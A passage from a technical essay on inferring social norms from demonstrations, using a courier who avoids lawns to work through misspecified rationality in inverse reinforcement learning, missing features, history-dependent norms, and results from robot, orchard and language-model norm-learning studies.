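The example also depends on β being the same everywhere. If the learner can fit one β for lawns and another for the rest of town, the sixteen good choices provide no evidence about the β for lawns. The best fit is again a courier who chooses at random, with even odds, at every lawn, and the lead falls back to 2.8 nats.

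Some recent methods let β vary, for good reasons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each task feature its own β, because a person demonstrating a movement may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on the neglected features, and the learner then assigns those features a high β. Horter and colleagues vary β from one comparison to the next, so that answers likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less. If either method treated norm-following as inattention or bias, it could lower β where the norm applies and discard the evidence for the norm. A reasonable compromise would be a prior that ties the β values together, so that the learner needs strong evidence to conclude that a person is careless only on lawns.

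### Why a wrong β can be harmless in theory

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in β. This result seems to make much of this worry unnecessary.

The framework treats a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner assumes a function f, but the demonstrator follows g. The demonstrator's policy is g(R\*), where R\* is the true reward, so the learner infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). The model f is *robust* to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the learner recovers an equivalent reward when the demonstrator does follow f.

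Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, and the looser one only requires them to have the same optimal policies. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust only to a wrong β.

The reason is again the scale ambiguity. If the true value is β and the learner assumes β̂, it recovers the true reward multiplied by β/β̂, up to changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect that ranking either. In a longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate add that the error in β may differ from one reward function to another.

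The stricter guarantee requires the demonstrator's reliability to be the same in every state, so it does not cover a person who is careful at road crossings and careless on footpaths. The looser guarantee still covers this person, because it applies to any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification by either standard.

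The guarantee also requires the learner to have access to the demonstrator's full policy, which in effect means unlimited data, and to be able to select any reward. Constraint inference usually violates the second condition by fixing the task reward in advance.

Consider a courier with β = 1 who follows a soft norm with penalty c. The learner takes the value of a minute as known, assumes β̂, and observes unlimited deliveries past one lawn. To match the proportion of detours, it must infer a penalty of

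ĉ = Δ + (β/β̂)(c − Δ).

With c = 2, Δ = 1 and β̂ = 3, the inferred penalty is 1.33. An agent that planned with the inferred reward would still go round this lawn, because the penalty outweighs the time saved by crossing. But it would walk across a larger lawn where crossing saves time worth 1.5, even though the true penalty of 2 makes going round better. If the learner could also have rescaled the value of a minute, it would have divided both that value and the true penalty by three, and the agent would have gone round.

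Underestimating β has the opposite effect. If the true β is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it infers a penalty of 4 instead of 2, and an agent using that reward would go round lawns that the courier would normally cross. Overestimating β therefore makes a soft norm easier to detect but, in this example, also makes it look weaker than it is.

If the learner saw both lawns, no single penalty would reproduce both proportions, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Skalse and Abate extend their results to restricted sets of rewards, but the definition still requires that the learner's model can produce the observed policy using a reward from that set.

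Similarly, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rescaling the reward makes up for a wrong β only if the rescaled reward stays within the learner's size limit. Even then some loss remains, because the paper scores a policy by its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and rescaling changes the balance between the two. The paper's bound on this loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so a 50% error allows 25 times the loss of a 10% error, and more demonstrations don't remove the loss.

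### Finite data

With a short record, β determines how quickly the learner revises its estimate of the reward, and a result about unlimited data does not address that. Skalse and Abate identify a deeper problem with finite samples in their follow-up paper. They measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They show that under any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational model, two nearly identical policies can come from rewards almost as far apart as the scale allows. Since a finite record gives only an estimate of the policy, the inferred reward may be far from the true one even when that estimate is close to the true policy.

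This can happen when the stakes are low. With β = 1, the courier crosses the lawn 50.25% of the time if crossing is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but it would take about 40,000 deliveries to bring the standard error down to half the difference between the percentages. This is a worst case, and a prior that favours simple rewards may exclude many such pairs. Still, the theorem about β does not protect a learner with only a few dozen observations.

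### A wrong discount rate or a wrong map

The tolerance for a wrong β doesn't extend to the discount rate or the dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads), which the analyst also has to supply. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that the standard models have no such robustness to mistakes in either. Their 2024 results show that, however small the mistake, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. In 2023 they had expected a slight mistake to do only slight harm.

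The discount rate matters because of the function h from the first section, which is added to the agent's reward when it arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves. The two amounts cancel only if the learner discounts the future at the right rate. Suppose the learner assumes 0.99 and the true rate is 0.98. An h of 1,000 on some state has no effect on behaviour at the assumed rate, so the learner cannot rule it out from the data. At the true rate, it leaves a bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 for reaching that state, which is far more than anything at stake in the courier's choice of route.

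The proof assumes that the learner can consider rewards with such an enormous h. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may avoid the problem, provided the set still contains the true reward. The opposite was true for β, where the guarantee relied on leaving the reward unrestricted and fixing part of the reward caused the problem.

Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics can also more directly make ordinary behaviour look like norm-following. Suppose the lawn is boggy, so crossing it takes as long as walking round. The courier loses no time by staying on the pavement, but a learner whose map assumes dry ground calculates that each detour takes an extra minute. The better the courier's other choices are, the more confidently the learner then concludes that there is a rule about the grass.

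## Norms the model cannot express

Every calculation so far assumed that the learner could represent the norm, and showed how much evidence it needs to infer that norm. But many learners have no term for the norm in their reward function. They fit norm-following behavior using the terms they do have, and treat whatever those terms can't explain as random error.

Maximum entropy IRL can either learn a norm or mistake it for random error, depending on its list of features. The method gives each feature of a path a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum. Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights by following the gradient of the likelihood. For each feature, the gradient is the demonstrators' average amount of that feature minus the average the model predicts. If drivers turn left less often than the model predicts, the weight on left turns falls. The fitting stops when the averages match.

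Suppose a fifth of the courier's choices are at lawns and the rest are on ordinary streets. The slower route always takes one extra minute. The courier goes round every lawn and takes the faster route everywhere else. If the features are minutes and lawn crossings, a model that starts with no aversion to grass expects crossings that never happen. The fit therefore keeps lowering the weight on crossings until the model expects almost none. Nothing in this procedure requires a concept of a rule. For a soft norm, the weights even come out right: with unlimited data from a courier with β = 1 and a penalty of 2, they settle at −1 per minute and −2 per crossing. (This assumes no regularisation, meaning no extra penalty on large weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the measured averages amounts to adding such a penalty, and a stronger one where the average is less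 certain.)

If we remove lawn crossings from the list, the only weight left is the one on minutes, which is equivalent to β. The courier spends an average of 0.2 extra minutes per choice, and the model can match this only by giving the slower route a probability of 20%. This is the norm-free fit from the last section, with β at about 1.39.

| | Extra minutes per choice | Slower route at lawns | Slower route elsewhere |
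|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | 0.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Model with minutes and lawn crossings | 0.2 | close to 100% | close to 0% |
| Model with minutes only | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

The minutes-only model wastes exactly as much time as the courier, but in the wrong places. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why matching averages looked like a good target. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's average for each feature earns the same true reward, whatever the weights are. This guarantee no longer holds if the demonstrator cares about something that isn't on the list.

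More data doesn't help. It only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise, with the standard error of the fitted β falling from about 0.56 after 20 choices to 0.056 after 2,000. In general, a model that can't represent the true behaviour converges on the behaviour it can represent that loses the least log-probability per observation on average. Here the loss is 0.50 nats per choice, which over twenty choices adds up to the norm's 10.0-nat lead in the last section. A learner without the norm never calculates that lead, because it has nothing to compare its own fit against. No record can refute the model outright either, because, as Gleave and Toyer note, it gives every possible set of demonstrations some probability.

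In practice, feature lists are short. Ziebart and colleagues described each taxi route with 22 counts covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. If Pittsburgh's drivers customarily avoided a particular street while a school was letting out, the model would have had no feature for it. The custom could only have appeared in the model as imprecise driving, or as changes to the weights of features that the street happened to have.

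### A feature nobody listed

A learner may still detect that something is missing, because a surprisingly low fitted β can be a warning sign. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the feature weights and β, and they call β its situational confidence. They fix the overall size of the weights so that values of β are comparable.

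If some combination of weights explains a demonstration, the robot assigns most of the probability to that combination and a high β. When no combination explains it, the robot favours the lowest values of β and spreads the probability over all the combinations. With β near zero, every combination predicts the same random behaviour, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's beliefs about the weights.

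In one experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot's confidence was low for every objective, and it fell further when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations.

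A different starting position changed the result. People again kept the cup away from their bodies, but some of their movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This inference was false, and β did not indicate the error. Similarly, if trees lined the pavement round every lawn in the courier's town, a learner with a feature for trees but none for grass would conclude that the courier likes shade.

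The robot's confidence could also be low when it had the right feature. It had a feature for closeness to the table, but the optimal movement lowers the cup to table height at once and keeps it there, while most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the objective clearly.

Bobu and colleagues also studied corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot estimates β by comparing the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A push meant to straighten a tilted cup makes little sense as an attempt to lower it, so the estimate is low. In a user study with another twelve people, a robot that learned less from such pushes ended up closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β when the correction concerned a feature both lacked (p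 = 0.001). When they had the feature, the two performed alike. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the robot that estimated β, but did not find it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, which makes sense, since it still could not represent what they were asking for.

For norms, how the robot responds to a low β matters as much as the estimate itself. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask the person, which might well reveal the rule. They also suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. If the person was correcting a breach of a norm, the robot would discard the evidence it needed.

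The warning can also fail to appear. They concede that a missing objective can look like slight noise, especially when the hypothesis space is large enough for some reward to fit almost anything, and that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who isn't Boltzmann-rational. The courier's fitted β of 1.39, for example, is higher than the default of 1 that researchers have often assumed, so it would not raise concern. The useful clue is where the poorly explained choices occur. Estimating β separately for each choice would give low values at every lawn and high values elsewhere, but someone would have to look for that pattern and think of grass as the explanation.

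### Rules that depend on what happened before

Some norms depend on past events, such as who took the last turn, who was there first, or whether someone has agreed. The rewards in standard IRL depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. If the state contains no record of the relevant event, no reward of this form can express the norm.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested a case involving consent. A caregiving robot should provide care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives no signal. The state records any signal at that step and whether the robot provided care at the step before, but not whether consent currently stands. In each of 500 trials, an agent that followed the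 norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and IRL inferred a reward from them. In every trial, an agent using the inferred reward chose wrongly on 30% to 70% of steps, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

In this small example, the state happens to contain enough history to follow the norm, although Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to missing history. The state records the robot's last action, and the robot can follow the norm perfectly by obeying a signal when there is one and otherwise repeating that action. The inferred reward couldn't produce this policy because it scored only states, not actions in states. The robot's action determines whether the next state records care, and the next signal is random, so giving care has the same consequences in every state. Under any such reward, the same action is therefore best in all six states. Always giving care, or never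 giving it, would be wrong about half the time, which fits the results.

The paper's point would hold if the example were changed slightly so that the state no longer recorded the robot's last action. The 80% of steps without a signal would then all look identical, so even the best policy would be wrong on half of them, or 40% of all steps, whatever reward it was maximising.

The experiment used the original type of IRL that Ng and Russell introduced, which has no Boltzmann noise, so it doesn't directly show a learner mistaking a norm for error. But a Boltzmann-rational model with the same six-state reward would make that mistake. It would have to give care the same probability in every state, and since the demonstrator provides care about half the time, the best fit is 50%. A caregiver who never ignored the patient's wishes would therefore be modeled as choosing at random.

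Kasenberg and colleagues accept that adding current consent to the state would work here, but they doubt that this approach works in general. A designer who knows which part of the past to include already more or less knows the norm, and has little need to infer it. The designer could include everything that might matter, but the only safe choice is the entire history, and an agent never encounters the same history twice. Shorter records also grow quickly. A single yes-or-no entry for current consent would be enough in this example, but a record of the signals from the last ten steps has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible values, and 11% of the time it contains no signal at all.

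The remaining option is for the learner to work out what to remember while it infers the goal. Kasenberg and colleagues favour this, and their approach searches for rules written in temporal logic, which include the necessary memory. They accept that a reward learner with another form of memory, such as a recurrent neural network, might also succeed, so their argument applies only to reward learners with a fixed state. Their approach doesn't solve the problem of missing features, because a logical rule about consent needs a symbol for consent, which someone has to supply. They didn't test their method on the consent task, and they expected it to take a long time to find such a complex rule.

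### Rules that switch on and off

Other norms depend on circumstances that have little to do with the task. A household robot should take care when entering a bathroom that might be occupied, but not when entering a kitchen. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues separate these circumstances, called the context, from the state of the task. Their method learns one reward function for each norm and a neural network that estimates from the context how much each norm matters. The agent acts on the weighted combination of these rewards, with Boltzmann noise.

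In one test, a waiter at a party had to approach guests who wanted something and avoid the others. A reward based only on position can't capture this, since standing next to the same guest is good at one moment and bad at the next. In the other test, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to drive to a supply point only if the runner stopped there. Even with a single supply point, maximum entropy IRL and a related maximum-likelihood method learned to help runners who stopped, but never got better at leaving the others alone. Guo and colleagues say this is because the methods couldn't distinguish the two situations. Their own method learned both to help the runners who stopped and to leave the others alone.

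Adding the context to the state is again possible in principle, but the number of contexts doubles with each guest. If each of five guests either wants a drink or doesn't, there are 32 contexts. The running time of the standard methods grew exponentially with the number of guests, while the new method's grew linearly. The demonstrations came from simulated experts, and Guo and colleagues told the learner which circumstances made up the context. Even with the new method, a learner that had no information about the guests' wishes could not represent a norm that depends on them.

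A hard norm can look soft when the model omits a circumstance the norm depends on. Suppose the neighbourhood keeps off the grass on weekdays but lets everyone cross at weekends. The courier works every day, always obeys the rule and otherwise takes the faster route. A learner with a feature for lawns but none for the day of the week is fitted to crossings on two days out of seven, or 29%. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, it infers a soft norm with a penalty of about 1.9 and predicts that the courier will cross on 29% of Mondays. The learner has found the norm, but it attributes the courier's compliance to a mild aversion and chance.

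### Never take the largest slice

What a norm allows can also depend on which other options are available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In Sen's best-known example, a guest likes cake but learned in childhood never to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one.

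The guest always follows one rule. *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (Baigent and Gaertner, 1996) gives a complete set of conditions for a version of it, in which the person takes the second-largest item if one item is larger than all the rest, and otherwise takes a largest one. By the usual standard, however, the guest's choices look inconsistent, because adding the large slice reverses the choice between the other two, although the guest doesn't eat it.

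Suppose a learner fits Luce's model, in which each slice has a fixed desirability, to equal numbers of choices from the two plates. The guest never takes the large slice, so its fitted desirability falls towards zero. If the small slice has a share p of the remaining desirability, the model assigns probability p to the guest's choice from the first plate and 1 − p to the choice from the second. The likelihood of both choices, p(1 − p), is highest at p = ½.

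| Slices on the plate | What the guest takes | Fitted probability of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Small, medium | Small | 50% |
| Small, medium, large | Medium | 50% |
| Small, medium, large, extra large (not in the data) | Large | close to 0 |

So the learner concludes that the guest strongly dislikes large slices and chooses between the other two at random with equal probability. If the host adds an extra-large slice, the guest takes the large one, which the model had all but ruled out. The fitted probabilities also depend on how often the host serves each kind of plate. If 80% of the plates hold two slices, the fitted share of the small slice rises to 80%, and the guest appears to prefer small slices with moderate reliability, even though the guest's manners haven't changed.

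This problem is harder than the one with near-copies of a route. Correcting for similarity would make the medium slice less likely to be chosen when a large one is added, since the two are more alike, but its actual chance rises from 0 to 100%. A different distribution of hidden reasons doesn't help either. In the economists' reading, a slice that doesn't have the highest total of two can't have the highest of three unless the totals change depending on which slices are on the plate.

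A designer who knows the guest's rule should describe the options fully enough for the reward model to express it. Taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when a larger one is there, and a feature for "largest available" lets an ordinary reward model fit the guest perfectly. But if the learner may describe every option differently on every plate, any pattern of choices becomes consistent and no choice helps predict the next. Something has to determine which differences between plates matter, and Sen argues that the choices alone can't do this.

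*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) replies to Sen by making the norm an explicit part of the theory. Its notion of *norm-conditional rationalisability* requires choices to be the best among the options that the norm permits. On this account, the guest likes cake and takes as much as manners allow. The theory takes the norm as given, but a learner would have to infer it.

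### How much a wrong model of people costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how well a learner infers rewards when it treats systematic behaviour as random error. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They scored each learner by the probability it finally assigned to the true reward. A learner that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could score worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one example, a person who can plan only a few steps ahead settles for a small reward nearby. The learner assumes the person has seen the larger reward further off, and infers that it can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

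Similarly, at lawns, the minutes-only model gives the courier's actual choice a probability of 20%, whereas guessing evenly between the two options would give it 50%.

A rough model of the bias was often enough. In many cases, a learner that was given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random error, and so did a learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. Biased behaviour could even be more informative than perfect behaviour if it was modelled correctly. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the learner gained almost no information about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the reward, which removed half of the learner's uncertainty. None of these simulated people followed norms, but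 it seems plausible that even a crude representation of a norm would work better than treating norm-following as noise.

A year later, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations in an environment with continuous actions, they construct a person whose behavior is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model's, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

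Their second theorem is more hopeful. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/κ) × D,

where κ measures how strong the concavity is. D is the average gap, in nats, between the person's real behaviour and what the assumed model predicts under the true reward, with each state weighted by how often the person visits it. Halving the gap therefore halves the bound. In grid worlds and a simulated moon landing, the reward error did shrink as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's behaviour. This also held when the demonstrator was a policy trained to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

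Unlike the robustness theorems of the last section, this bound allows almost any kind of deviation that is small on average. But it assumes that the data identify the true parameters, and it covers only the parameters that the learner has. Suppose the courier has β = 3 on ordinary streets, never crosses a lawn, and faces a lawn in only one choice in a hundred. The average gap is then 0.03 nats. A learner whose only feature is minutes fits a β of 2.81, an error of 6%, so its estimate of how much the courier values time is nearly right. But at lawns, where the courier always takes the detour, it gives the detour a probability of only 5.7%.

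## Few demonstrations and norms that seldom apply

Even a learner that can represent a rule about grass will miss it if the courier seldom comes near a lawn. Learning the rule depends on the number of *occasions*, meaning choices at which someone who ignored the norm would probably have broken it. At most of these, following the norm means giving something up. A demonstration may include no occasions, for example when the courier makes a delivery along a street without lawns.

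With β = 1 and prior odds of 1 to 100, the learner needed five detours in a row before the soft norm with penalty 2 became more likely than not. If one delivery in twenty passes a lawn, five detours take about a hundred deliveries on average. There is a 44% chance that a hundred deliveries include fewer than five lawns, and a researcher who wants to be 95% sure of five needs about 180 deliveries. A courier who follows this soft norm also crosses the lawn 27% of the time, which raises the average to about 220 deliveries.

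The deliveries without lawns help the learner judge the courier's competence, but they contain no direct evidence about grass. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that demonstrations from a single environment can leave parts of the reward undetermined, however many the researcher collects.

The number of occasions also depends on how broadly the learner frames the norm. Suppose the courier walks round a hundred different lawns, once each. If the learner uses a separate hypothesis of a hard ban for each lawn, it gets 1.31 nats of evidence for each ban, which raises the probability of that ban from 1% to only 3.6%. If it uses a single hypothesis of one rule about all grass, it gets 131 nats of evidence for that rule. Broad rules are much easier to learn from rare occasions, though they may also cover lawns where people are free to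 walk.

### How a threshold turns weak evidence into no norm

Suppose the courier has made only four detours, and each provides one nat of evidence for the soft norm. The probability of the norm is then 35%. A learner that reports only its most probable explanation will report that there is no norm, and whoever uses the report can't tell this case from one in which the courier crossed every time.

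Many methods are built to favor simple explanations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a family of constraint-inference methods, as a search for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most probable. This preference keeps the learner from forbidding everything it hasn't seen, but it also makes the learner less likely to infer a norm supported by only a few occasions in the demonstrations.

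Some acceptance rules can exclude a rare norm permanently, however many demonstrations the learner sees. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the model's fit to the demonstrations by less than a set threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over demonstrations. A hard norm about lawns provides 1.31 nats of evidence each time it applies, but if only one delivery in twenty passes a lawn, it improves the average by only 0.066 nats. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner would still reject the norm after a thousand deliveries, even though the total evidence for it would be 66 nats. The norm would have to apply in at least one delivery in thirteen to be accepted. Lowering the threshold admits rarer norms but also more false ones.

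A learner that uses probabilities throughout doesn't have this problem, because its evidence accumulates. How much evidence it needs still depends on its prior and its acceptance threshold. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each candidate norm a prior probability of 5% and accepted it at 95%. The odds therefore have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, which takes ln 361, or about 5.9 nats, of evidence.

### Learning norms in the orchard

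The simulated orchard of earlier sections is an example of what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call a *norm-augmented Markov game*. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents act in a shared environment, each with its own reward, and their joint actions determine what happens next. The augmented version gives each agent a prior over which norms everyone else mostly complies with, and a cost C for breaking each one. An agent's reward for an action becomes

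task reward − Σ P(ν) × C(ν),

where the sum runs over the norms ν that the action breaks, and P(ν) is the agent's current belief in each.

An agent learns the norms by watching the others, assuming that they know the norms and plan accordingly. It predicts their actions with the action-by-action Boltzmann-rational model at β = 1, using the total reward they can expect when they also have to respect the norm in question. The observed agents always took the action their planner rated best, so the learner allowed for errors that they weren't making.

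The main experiment had three experienced agents: a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian". All three were certain of the same five norms, two prohibitions and three obligations. A newcomer had 300 steps to work out which of 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) were in force. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran the experiment 13 times.

The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error, without modelling the other agents' planning, had needed millions. The exception was the farmer's hard-to-fulfil duty to pay the cleaner. The newcomer's average belief in this duty ended at 40%, eight times its starting value, so the observations were evidence for the duty in at least some runs. But a learner that is 40% confident in a norm, and complies only above 95%, behaves as if the norm didn't exist. Oldenburg and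 Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner would distinguish failing to comply from having no norm to comply with.

In another of their experiments, norms that few agents could demonstrate died out. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps, and a novice in the same role replaced each agent that died. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, because every novice could learn it from five others. But only cleaners demonstrate a cleaner's duties, so a novice cleaner had just one agent to watch. The population eventually forgot all its obligations, even with lives of 600 steps. Scarce observation was probably not the only cause. Every ten steps, the agents redrew the set of norms they would follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave novices even less to learn from.

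### Norms that nobody follows

The newcomer in the orchard also inferred many norms that didn't exist. *Recall* is the share of real norms that the learner accepts, and *precision* is the share of accepted norms that are real. With five real norms, the averages below imply roughly how many norms of each kind the learner had accepted:

| Share of the 300 steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms accepted | False norms accepted |
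|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, about two-thirds of the norms the newcomer had accepted were false. When only one norm was in force, final precision was 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms.

The newcomer's threshold for accepting a norm was already 95%, so if its beliefs had been well calibrated, at least 95% of the norms it accepted would have been real. Only 32% were, which points to a fault in how it calculated its beliefs rather than a threshold that was too low. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan looked through the individual runs and found two main causes.

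One type of error was the "accidentally fulfilled prohibition". For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move while more than 55% of the river is polluted. The agents had no such rule. They avoided that situation because they followed a norm of regularly cleaning the river, and the newcomer mistook this side effect for a second norm.

The other cause was overlap between candidate norms. The list included separate duties to clean the river at pollution levels from 30% to 60%, in steps of 5%, and behaviour that supports one of these usually supports its neighbours. To keep the computation manageable, the newcomer used a *mean-field approximation*, updating its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one. This prevents one norm from explaining away the evidence for another.

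Suppose the courier makes five detours round a large lawn in the north of the town. A hard ban on all lawns, one on large lawns and one on northern lawns all predict the detours equally well. With a prior of 5% for each ban and β = 1, a learner that updates each ban separately gives each a probability of 97% and accepts all three. A learner that considers them jointly assigns a 99% probability to at least one ban holding, but only 35% to each particular ban.

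More data made precision worse in the orchard, because the unwarranted evidence accumulated along with the real evidence. But in the grid tests of *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), both false and missed constraints became rarer as demonstrations increased.

Language models can also hold on to a false norm. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated communities, such as a café, with an arbitrary hidden norm. A model had 200 steps to learn the norm from what others did and from public sanctions, which marked each violation with a red cross. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted it, and revised it only after it was sanctioned itself.

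Across the runs, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching agents comply. A record like the courier's, which contains only compliance, would be the least useful kind for them. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed 95.7% of the tasks in familiar layouts, but only 55.3% without breaking the norm. Li and colleagues had designed every test so that the shortest path broke the norm, which meant the norm applied every time. Not knowing the norm was a bigger obstacle than being unable to follow it. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%.

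However, the models did not treat every regularity as a rule. Li and colleagues chose eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no sanction. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, although it performed worse on two of the eight norms.

### Treating every observed action as a duty

The opposite strategy to a sceptical prior is to assume that everything people do is required. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, propose a learner that treats the first action it sees in any state as obligatory. If it later sees a different action in that state, it reclassifies both as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen as forbidden, unless it receives instruction or evidence to the contrary.

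This learner concludes after only one delivery that the courier must walk round the lawn. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* cites a similar finding in three-year-olds, who watched one person use a new object in an arbitrary way and protested when someone else used it differently.

Scheutz and Little tested the rule in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers had to find the baskets without bumping into walls, shelves or each other. The learner watched 1,000 demonstrations by a trained program. It found a single obligatory action in 278 (80%) of the 349 positions where a shopper had a choice. It then had to practise only where several actions were permitted. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training and committed no violations. A standard reinforcement learner, which received a penalty for each violation, took about 1,500 practice runs to become reliable.

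For the full shopping trip, a second procedure looked for changes common to two recorded trips. One shopper bought chicken and the other lettuce. From these two trips, the procedure inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, have food in it, pay and be at the exit. Paying is a real norm, but having food in the basket is just the purpose of going to a supermarket.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner calls obligatory may simply be the best one, and that a forbidden action may merely be worse. Most of the 278 obligations must be of this kind, because the simulator monitors twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, blocking the exit and standing too close to other shoppers, and none of them requires a shopper to walk north at a particular spot. The rule doesn't take into account whether the demonstrator gave anything up by acting, so it treats convenient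 shortcuts and sacrifices as equally binding.

This matters little to a robot that repeats the same task in the same shop, but it matters more when something changes. The learned rules refer to positions in one floor plan and don't transfer to another. If the robot ends up by chance somewhere no demonstrator has been, every action there counts as forbidden, and it has no guidance on how to leave. Also, if even one courier steps onto the lawn by mistake, crossing becomes permitted, and no number of later detours will make the detour obligatory again.

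### What each mistake costs

How much evidence a learner should require depends on what it loses by being wrong. Suppose a robot has reached the lawn and believes with probability p that there is a norm. Going round costs Δ for certain. Crossing costs c if the norm is real and nothing if it isn't. Going round is the better choice when p × c is greater than Δ, so the threshold is

p > Δ/c.

With Δ = 1, β = 1, prior odds of 1 to 100 and lawns on one delivery in twenty, the threshold has a large effect on how many deliveries the learner must see:

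| Cost of breaking the norm, c | Threshold for p | Evidence needed | Detours needed | Deliveries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 95% | 7.5 nats | 12 | about 240 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.6 nats | 5 | about 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.7 nats | 2 | about 40 |
| 200 | 0.5% | none | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the courier's own aversion to crossing is also c, and that the courier makes a detour at every lawn.

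A fixed threshold of 95% is right only if breaking a real norm is barely worse than complying with it. In the orchard, an apple adds 1 to the agent's reward and violating a prohibition subtracts 1, so the high threshold suits an agent that would get no apple if it complied. If there is another apple three steps further on, the agent loses only about 0.3 by waiting for it, and should comply once its belief in the prohibition reaches about 30%. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's reward formula, which weights the penalty for each violation by the agent's belief in the norm, makes this adjustment automatically. They used the fixed threshold because planning over every possible combination of norms is difficult.

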